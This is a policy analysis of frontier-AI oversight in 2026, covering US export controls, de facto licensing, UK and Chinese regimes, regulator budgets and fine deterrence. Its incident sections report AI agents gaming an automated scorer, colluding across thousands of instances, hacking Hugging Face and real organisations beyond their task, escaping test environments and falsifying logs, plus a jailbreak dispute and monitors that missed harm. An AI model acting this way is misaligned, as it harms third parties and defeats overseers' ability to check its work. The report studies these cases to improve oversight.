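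Officials presented the finished framework to the leading developers at the White House in early August and decided not to publish it. It tests models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives more detail from people familiar with the framework. Companies submit models that are almost ready for launch, and officials from several agencies review them. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, although these include the Chinese models that most worry Washington. It also reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the review, which would be a rare restriction on a company's internal use of its own system. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in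 *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and who has seen it.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has its own agreements with developers. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that developers may give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. These versions refuse fewer requests, which helps testers measure what the models can do. According to SSTI's summary, CAISI's mandate is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Alignment fits this mandate poorly, because a hidden objective is hard to demonstrate.

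### How the Commerce Department forced a withdrawal

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic. Its method, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), was an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

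The dispute was about whether users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, not about whether the model was aligned. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak (a way to bypass the safeguards), and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said this had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

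Voluntary testing had not protected the company. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and private testers had worked with Anthropic, together spending thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The claim that nobody can bypass these safeguards is an absence claim, so a single demonstration refutes it. A workable rule would have to state how serious a jailbreak must be before a model has to come off the market.

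On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, another part of the department (S&P Global, 2026). CAISI's agreements give it no power to stop a release, but the department has now shown that it can stop one by other means.

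### Is using a model an "export"?

The letter cited two legal grounds. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown notes that this rule concerns specific countries, including China and Russia, whereas the letter covered every foreign person.

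The hardest question is whether someone who prompts a model and gets an answer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this an export is a considerable stretch. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. But a release has to reveal the technology, and a Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code. The department itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

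The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers do this. The essay responds by analogy that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the version of a program that computers run as a release, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers could themselves count as controlled technology if they help people build cyberweapons. He finds the legal basis plausible, but the letter restricted whole models, not particular answers.

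An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later. If no court rules, the next developer to receive such a letter will have to decide whether to obey before knowing whether the letter is lawful. Most would probably obey, because breaking export controls can bring criminal penalties.

### Does this amount to licensing?

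OpenAI changed its plans for GPT-5.6 two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. At the government's request, it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process should become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

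The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. The think tank leans left, but critics elsewhere on the political spectrum agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute described a "de facto licensing regime" created out of public view.

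On the other hand, the order disclaims any licence, and OpenAI agreed to the delay, which lasted 12 days. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* notes that officials do not block releases under the CAISI agreements. But according to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers now know his bureau can restrict their models if they stay outside the order's procedure. That gives developers a strong reason to wait for approval, even without a formal licence requirement.

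The arrangement has no published standard, set procedure or right of appeal, which protect applicants and the public in a licensing system. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects that outsiders cannot check the decisions. For example, it says, an administration could secretly choose its own party's national committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other party's. The reviews also provide almost no public evidence about safety, because outsiders don't know the test or the score needed to pass.

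### Consumer protection and the states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection law, including the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and can subpoena a company's internal records. It has issued subpoenas in an inquiry into AI developers. The FTC could act if a developer advertised a model as trustworthy while the developer's own tests showed that the model often behaved deceptively. Investigators could then obtain unpublished test results, but the legal question would be whether the company misled its customers, not whether the model is aligned.

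California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, including when the developer fails to follow its own safety framework. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, where SB 53's full duties begin, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, compared with a maximum of at least 3% under the EU AI Act. The difference is greater for larger companies because the American maximums are fixed. Several violations could add up to more, and a lawsuit also brings bad publicity, but the fines alone are unlikely to change a leading developer's release plans.

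These cases would depend on documents. If a developer promised in its framework to test every model for deception and then skipped the test, an attorney general could prove it from the company's records. But there might be no violation if the developer ran the test and a deceptive model passed.

The federal government also opposes state regulation of AI. According to CSIS, an executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. OpenAI has proposed a compromise that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls "reverse federalism". Under this proposal, Congress would copy the main state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, into federal law, then override the state laws and strengthen CAISI. This could weaken enforcement, depending on who could bring cases under the federal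 version.

### Bills in Congress

After OpenAI's agent escaped in July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded within days by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of models that cost $100 million or more to train to keep the technical ability to slow them down or shut them off, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. California dropped a similar requirement along with SB 1047, and CSIS found that the newer state bills it compared leave it out.

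A shutdown requirement doesn't depend on anyone verifying a model's objectives first. Developers can largely shut down models that run on their own computers, as Anthropic did in June when it disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 within hours. It is much harder to recall copies of an open-weight model, or of a model that has copied itself elsewhere. A shutdown also helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

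The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that AI governance belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security apparatus. A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* reports that Warner was also among the senators who wrote to the administration on 3 August demanding answers about its approach.

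In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an independent, industry-funded organisation to test frontier models before release. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) reports that the tests would cover hacking, biology and deception. They could be voluntary at first and later become a condition of release in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Of these American proposals, Hassabis's comes closest to a test of alignment, but testing whether a model can deceive would not show whether it tends to do so.

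Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, wants Congress to address incidents first, with mandatory reports and the power to investigate serious cases. This requires less advanced science than a release standard does, because investigators would examine something that had already happened.

### Britain: access without power

AISI is part of the British government's technology department. It tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to demand a model or block its release. Even so, it has published more about alignment, including its investigation of Mythos 5's attacks, than the American bodies that test models before release.

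The case for this arrangement is that it produces early access and frank results. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June, around the time the European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos. An agreement can also change as fast as the models do, whereas a statute that named particular tests might soon be out of date. Because AISI's findings do not automatically stop a release, developers have less reason to hide problems from it or fight its conclusions in court. A British power to block releases might also achieve little if the developer could release the model everywhere else.

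The case against relying on voluntary access is that the developer decides how much AISI sees. When AISI assessed GPT-6 Astra, for example, it had to work from incomplete summaries of the model's reasoning. A regulator with legal powers could have demanded the full text. AISI also needs the goodwill of the companies it assesses, which could make it reluctant to criticise them. Its critical findings about Mythos 5 are evidence against such reluctance so far, but AISI could not have required Anthropic to act on them.

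British access also depends on the American government. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June applied to foreign nationals anywhere, so as written it covered AISI's British testers as well as ordinary customers. Conner also asks whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. A British law could require a company to provide access, but an American company could not comply if its own government forbade it.

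Parliament could give AISI a right to examine models without a veto over releases. That would deal with the missing reasoning text and keep most of the advantages of a body that does not issue licences, but it would do less about American export controls.

### China: approval before release

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm, a process overseen by the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, calls this a government veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say. It warns that American vetting before release could move in the same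 direction.

A technical standard from 2024 shows what the assessment measures. It lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and breaches of privacy or commercial rights. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

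These are measurable requirements with a pass mark, which American and European law mostly lacks. In one sense they test alignment, since they check whether a model acts as the state intends, but they cover only its answers to questions. A model could pass while hiding an objective or behaving badly as an agent with access to other people's computers. The pass marks are also far too low to catch rare, serious failures, since a model could answer one question in ten unacceptably and still meet the 90% requirement.

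The 2024 standard describes AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself as a long-term risk that developers should watch, but includes no test for it. The Interim Measures also exempt systems that companies develop or use without offering them to the Chinese public, so the assessment would not cover an unreleased model that escaped during internal testing.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping presented China as the natural leader of international efforts to govern AI. Twenty-nine countries joined a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Next Web described the plan as light on specifics, so the plan gives developers little idea what they might have to show about loss of control.

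## What did the incidents of 2026 show about outside checking?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the attack and cut off the agents' access before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. No American law clearly required OpenAI to report the incident, and the only outsiders who examined the agents' records did so on terms that OpenAI set.

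### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from the internet and from one another. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

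Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that nobody could complete within the rules, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got those answers, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

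According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents' reasoning showed that they had identified the attack as outside their task. Even so, Wijk and colleagues found that of the 533 agents that had been using the shared message channel for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. A developer therefore can't count on agents to restrain one another.

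### Who noticed, and when?

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The company's technical report gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym test but advise that the test need not stop |
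| 5 July | Staff find an administrator-level break-in on an internal service that the agents use, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
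| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems prompts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know that agents were exchanging messages, although other staff had seen it in May and June. An auditor with access to the alert records and permission to interview staff could have spotted this without any new science, and could have asked in late June why the test was still running.

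American authorities first heard of the attack from its victim. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. It is less clear when the authorities learned who was behind the attack. On 23 July, the FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had informed it. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Common Dreams reports that several attorneys general expressed interest in looking into the incident. The European Commission, by contrast, heard about the incident from OpenAI before the public did.

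State laws on reporting incidents probably would not have changed this. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all use SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. Because the attack injured nobody, only the category for models that deceive their developers could apply. That category requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, which they think would be the hardest condition to meet.

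They wrote in July, before Wijk and colleagues reported that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. That finding strengthens the case that the agents used deception. But when the agents reasoned about the falsification, they considered how to fool the automated scorer, not people, and the condition about catastrophic risk would still apply.

Arnold and Llerena also object that the laws' duty to report depends on information that the report is supposed to produce, because a developer may not know whether an incident involved deception until someone has investigated it. Even a compulsory report doesn't have to contain much more than the date and a short summary.

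### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders examine how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps in their draft reports. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. This was better evidence than AISI had when it tested GPT-6 Astra using incomplete summaries.

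OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July and to seven agreed questions, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Several important subjects were out of scope:

- the earlier incidents during training, and the agents' break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July;
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced it;
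- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies worked.

The investigators also could not run the internal research model. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore establish much of what the agents had done, but could not test why. AISI reran Mythos 5 with edited information to see whether its behaviour changed. A similar experiment might have shown, for example, whether the agents would still have attacked if their tasks had been possible.

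METR took no payment, but the investigators used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The company could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It let them quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company had contained more than 100. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

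Even on these terms, the inquiry corrected news reports, which had generally described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. The investigators told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers and put nearly all their effort into convincing the scorer that they had obtained them legitimately (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). This matters for alignment because agents that work to mislead whoever checks them are harder to supervise than agents that only cheat.

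### Can investigators trust the records?

To check how complete their data was, Wijk and colleagues randomly chose 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message channel. In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Fortune asks why OpenAI had not preserved the other 10% or so. Wijk and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to resets of the agents' computing environments, and some transcripts also appeared to end early.

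The agents had also falsified parts of the record of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test of the technique, but more skilful falsification would be harder to detect, so they could not rule out having missed some. Records are normally an inspector's best protection against a misleading account, but they are much less useful if the system under inspection can alter them. Developers could reduce the problem by keeping a second copy of the logs where no agent can reach it, and an auditor could check that they do.

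The amount of material was another obstacle. Most of the 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they averaged one million tokens, or about 750,000 words of ordinary English, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each. Reading them all would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

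Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but were not confident that they would have detected them. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that they did not believe the model had deceived them, but there was no way to confirm it. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would be a useful check, since two unrelated models are less likely to share a bias, but OpenAI would have to let that model read its confidential records.

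### Was the inquiry independent?

The investigators defend the arrangement as a strong precedent. OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, answered their questions and gave them more data on request. They also disclose that the main weakness of their position is METR's dependence on good relationships with developers. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions.

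According to Fortune, Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Other critics argue that no inquiry on these terms could be independent. OpenAI chose the period, supplied the evidence and the computing credits, could remove passages, and will decide whether to invite METR again. These terms matter even if the investigators were honest, because they could answer seven questions truthfully without examining an eighth whose answer was the most damaging.

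The published findings deserve considerable weight because the investigators reported facts that embarrassed OpenAI and listed the gaps in their own evidence. But the critics are right about the excluded questions, which included those most relevant to whether OpenAI's other models are aligned. The inquiry was close to the lowest level of assurance on the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, at which an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides.

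No public body could easily have done better. Arnold and Llerena write in an article quoted by Common Dreams that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident's technical facts. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

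Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

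Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting the search, but it had apparently held the evidence for up to three months without noticing. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either. Hugging Face detected and investigated an attack, but a regulator that waits for victims to complain will miss break-ins that the victims don't notice.

The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of runs the search had overlooked, while assembling transcripts for METR to examine. Preparing for an outside check had therefore exposed an incident before METR began its work. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. This search found no other case as severe. That is reassuring, but the evidence that there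 are no others comes from one company's model reviewing the conduct of the same company's models.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it reached was simulated. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that Claude had behaved recklessly. It also said it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Its tests showed that new monitors that read chains of thought would have missed the worst of the main incidents, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. So a developer's first account of an incident can be wrong even when the developer discloses it promptly and voluntarily.

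### Independent investigations of causes

METR had already documented similar incidents in a May 2026 report on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report describes 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists examples such as escaping test environments, inventing results and covering their tracks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and by what it did to avoid detection. The 44 incidents show that the problem extends beyond one test or one company, but not how often agents misbehave. Estimating that would require knowing how many tasks the agents performed and how many incidents nobody noticed.

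After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that developers log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigation or reviewing it thoroughly. The researchers would first establish what happened, then look for the cause. They could search the training data for similar behaviour that training had rewarded, or retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. The inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this, while the agreement that METR later signed with Anthropic comes closer:

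| | METR's proposal | Inquiry at OpenAI | Agreement with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on the premises | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |
| Transcripts | Complete | About 1,300, almost all from one week | Includes some from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers | Staff may share confidential information |
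| Running the models | All models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | In July, Anthropic said it was discussing access to the relevant models |

Anthropic agreed to these terms voluntarily, though, and another developer could refuse them. Cotra told Axios that making test environments more secure is a "losing battle" if the agents keep the same motives and become more capable. She wants uniformly enforced minimum standards for every company.

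Voluntary disclosure also gives companies a reason not to look for problems. Anthropic searched its records and had to announce embarrassing results, which a developer that never searched would have avoided. KQED notes that only OpenAI and Anthropic among frontier developers have publicly disclosed containment failures, and that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others does not mean they had none. A regulator could remove the advantage of not looking by requiring every developer to run a search like Anthropic's and report the result, even if it finds nothing. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit some reports in anonymous or combined form, so that those that look hardest for problems do not suffer for it.

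## Do regulators have the staff, money and knowledge to check?

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers over frontier developers, but only about 70 people to enforce the whole AI Act. Britain's AISI has more technical experts but can't compel anyone. America's CAISI can't compel anyone either, and it has little money.

### Counting the AI Office's staff

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from 35 to 145, mostly because they count different things. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the whole office had 145 people in six teams. Two teams enforce the Act, regulation and compliance, with 34 people, and AI safety, with 38. Some of the others promote research and innovation and have little to do with enforcement. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives almost the same total for the two enforcement teams, 71.

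The lowest figures probably describe only one of these teams. The Next Web reports that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI counts about 35 working on enforcement. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. These small differences may just reflect different dates.

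Reports also conflict on whether the Commission has added staff. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes 38 additional people who will begin monitoring companies. But Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed these posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and Politis expects about 40 openings during 2027. If the Commission fills all 38 posts and assigns them to the two enforcement teams, those teams will have 110 people in total.

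That would still be well short of what outside experts have recommended. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Not all of the present 72 are available for that job, because the compliance team also handles other parts of the Act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for more than 200 people by 2025 in *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). In May 2026, he and four colleagues from other parties warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks.

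The office is growing, though. Voss counted about 30 people working on the Act in December 2024. If his count is comparable with the 72 in July 2026, the enforcement teams have added about 26 people a year and at that rate would reach 160 around the end of 2029. But their work is growing too. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 people for new duties alone, including a larger share of enforcement across the EU.

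### Budgets and pay

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its funding as £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its staff at roughly 100 and its funding at £360 million. That staff figure probably covers only technical employees, since Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that AISI had about 250 employees in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical. The £360 million is probably a total for several years.

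CAISI is much smaller, with about an eighth of AISI's budget. Congress gave it $10 million of the $55 million for AI work at NIST, its parent agency, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The administration has asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 budget year, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The extra money would pay for testing related to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological threats, and for analysing Chinese models, but the listed uses do not include alignment.

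CAISI also has trouble with its leadership and independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The government has renamed the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre no longer publishes its findings on how safely models perform, and two former officials said the White House had asked its staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials could alter or mute unwelcome results. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

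California's attorney general's office and its Office of Emergency Services handle SB 53. Neither exists to test AI models, so both would need to hire or borrow people who can tell a good risk assessment from a poor one.

Developers have far more money than any of these bodies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the financial disclosures Anthropic made in October before a planned share listing. The company had $131 billion on hand and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was $3.9 billion, or about $21 million a day. CAISI's annual budget equals about half a day of that cash flow, and AISI's equals about four days.

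Checking a model costs much less than building one, so a regulator doesn't have to match a developer's spending, but it can't check cheaply either. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that cheap tests can underestimate a model's abilities. A model that fails to break into a network with $100 of computing might succeed with $10,000. A regulator that can afford only the $100 test may clear a model that a well-funded criminal could misuse. The METR and Redwood inquiry at OpenAI used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, equal to 4% of CAISI's annual budget, to study a single incident.

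Public supercomputers only partly solve this problem. AISI can use them to run models whose weights it holds, but it has to test most commercial models on the developers' systems.

Low pay may be harder to fix than small budgets. Transformer found that AI Office job advertisements in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading developers can easily earn $1 million or more. AISI pays up to £145,000 (about $195,000), and senior leaders can earn more. Some of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers to work there, but a regulator can't count on always finding such people.

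The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, whereas AISI accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. The Office's hiring also takes months, and some applicants have accepted other jobs while waiting. In autumn 2025 it still had no lead scientific adviser, more than nine months after applications closed. It has since appointed one, according to Mätzler.

### Would a fine deter a developer?

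The AI Act caps fines at 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum is 3%, or about 11 days' revenue (0.03 × 365). The €15 million maximum is a heavier penalty for smaller companies. A company with a turnover of €100 million could lose 15% of it, or about 55 days' revenue.

The fixed American penalties are much smaller. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in every ten and a half minutes or so.

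A developer deciding whether to break a rule would also consider the chance of being punished. If the regulator detects and punishes the breach with probability p, and the fine is F, the expected penalty is pF. A developer that cared only about money would break the rule whenever its gain was larger than pF.

Suppose the $50 billion developer would earn $10 million in extra profit for each day it released a new model early, and puts its chance of being punished at 20%. The table shows how many days early it would have to release the model for that profit to equal the expected penalty.

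| Maximum penalty | Amount | Equivalent in revenue | Early release that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes | 29 minutes |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes | 86 minutes |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days | 30 days |

The EU's Code of Practice recommends 20 business days for outside evaluation, or about 28 calendar days. The developer would gain $280 million by skipping the evaluation, slightly less than the expected EU fine of $300 million, which assumes a 20% chance of the maximum fine. If the chance were 15%, the expected fine would fall to $225 million and skipping the evaluation would be profitable. It would also be profitable at 20% if the Commission usually imposed half the maximum. In practice, a fine might arrive years later, after the company had earned its profit.

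These figures are invented, but they illustrate why staffing matters to deterrence. Legislators set the maximum fine, while the chance of detection depends largely on the regulator's staff and access. Raising that chance from 20% to 40% increases the expected penalty as much as doubling the fine. Raising the chance of detection is easier for some breaches than for others. A skipped evaluation leaves a gap in the records that an ordinary investigator can find. But if nobody can detect a hidden objective, even an enormous fine gives the developer almost no extra reason to look for one.

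Developers also care about customers, staff and possible lawsuits. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any regulator ordering it to. The calculation therefore measures only the incentive from the penalty, which would matter most when a company was under pressure to release a model.

An order to withdraw a model can cost much more than a fine. Suppose EU customers provide a fifth of the same developer's revenue, all of it from one model. Withdrawing that model would cost the developer about $27 million in revenue a day. The total loss would exceed the maximum fine after 55 days and reach $5 billion after six months. Withdrawal would also end the early sales that made the breach worthwhile, and customers who switched to a rival might not return.

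But the threat of withdrawal works only if the developer expects the regulator to carry it out. If the developer thinks there is a 2% chance of a six-month withdrawal, the expected loss is $100 million, a third of the expected fine. Withdrawing the model would disrupt every business that relies on it, and the Commission would have to defend its evidence in court. The developer's lawyers would know that a regulator without enough technical staff to build that case would probably hesitate.

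### What developers know that regulators don't

A developer normally decides which tests to run and which results to publish. Suppose an unsafe model has a 50% chance of passing any one version of a test. If the developer runs five independent versions, the model has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of passing at least one. A regulator who sees only the pass will think the model much safer than the full results suggest. The AI Office could ask for every version the developer ran, but its staff would need to understand testing well enough to know to do so.

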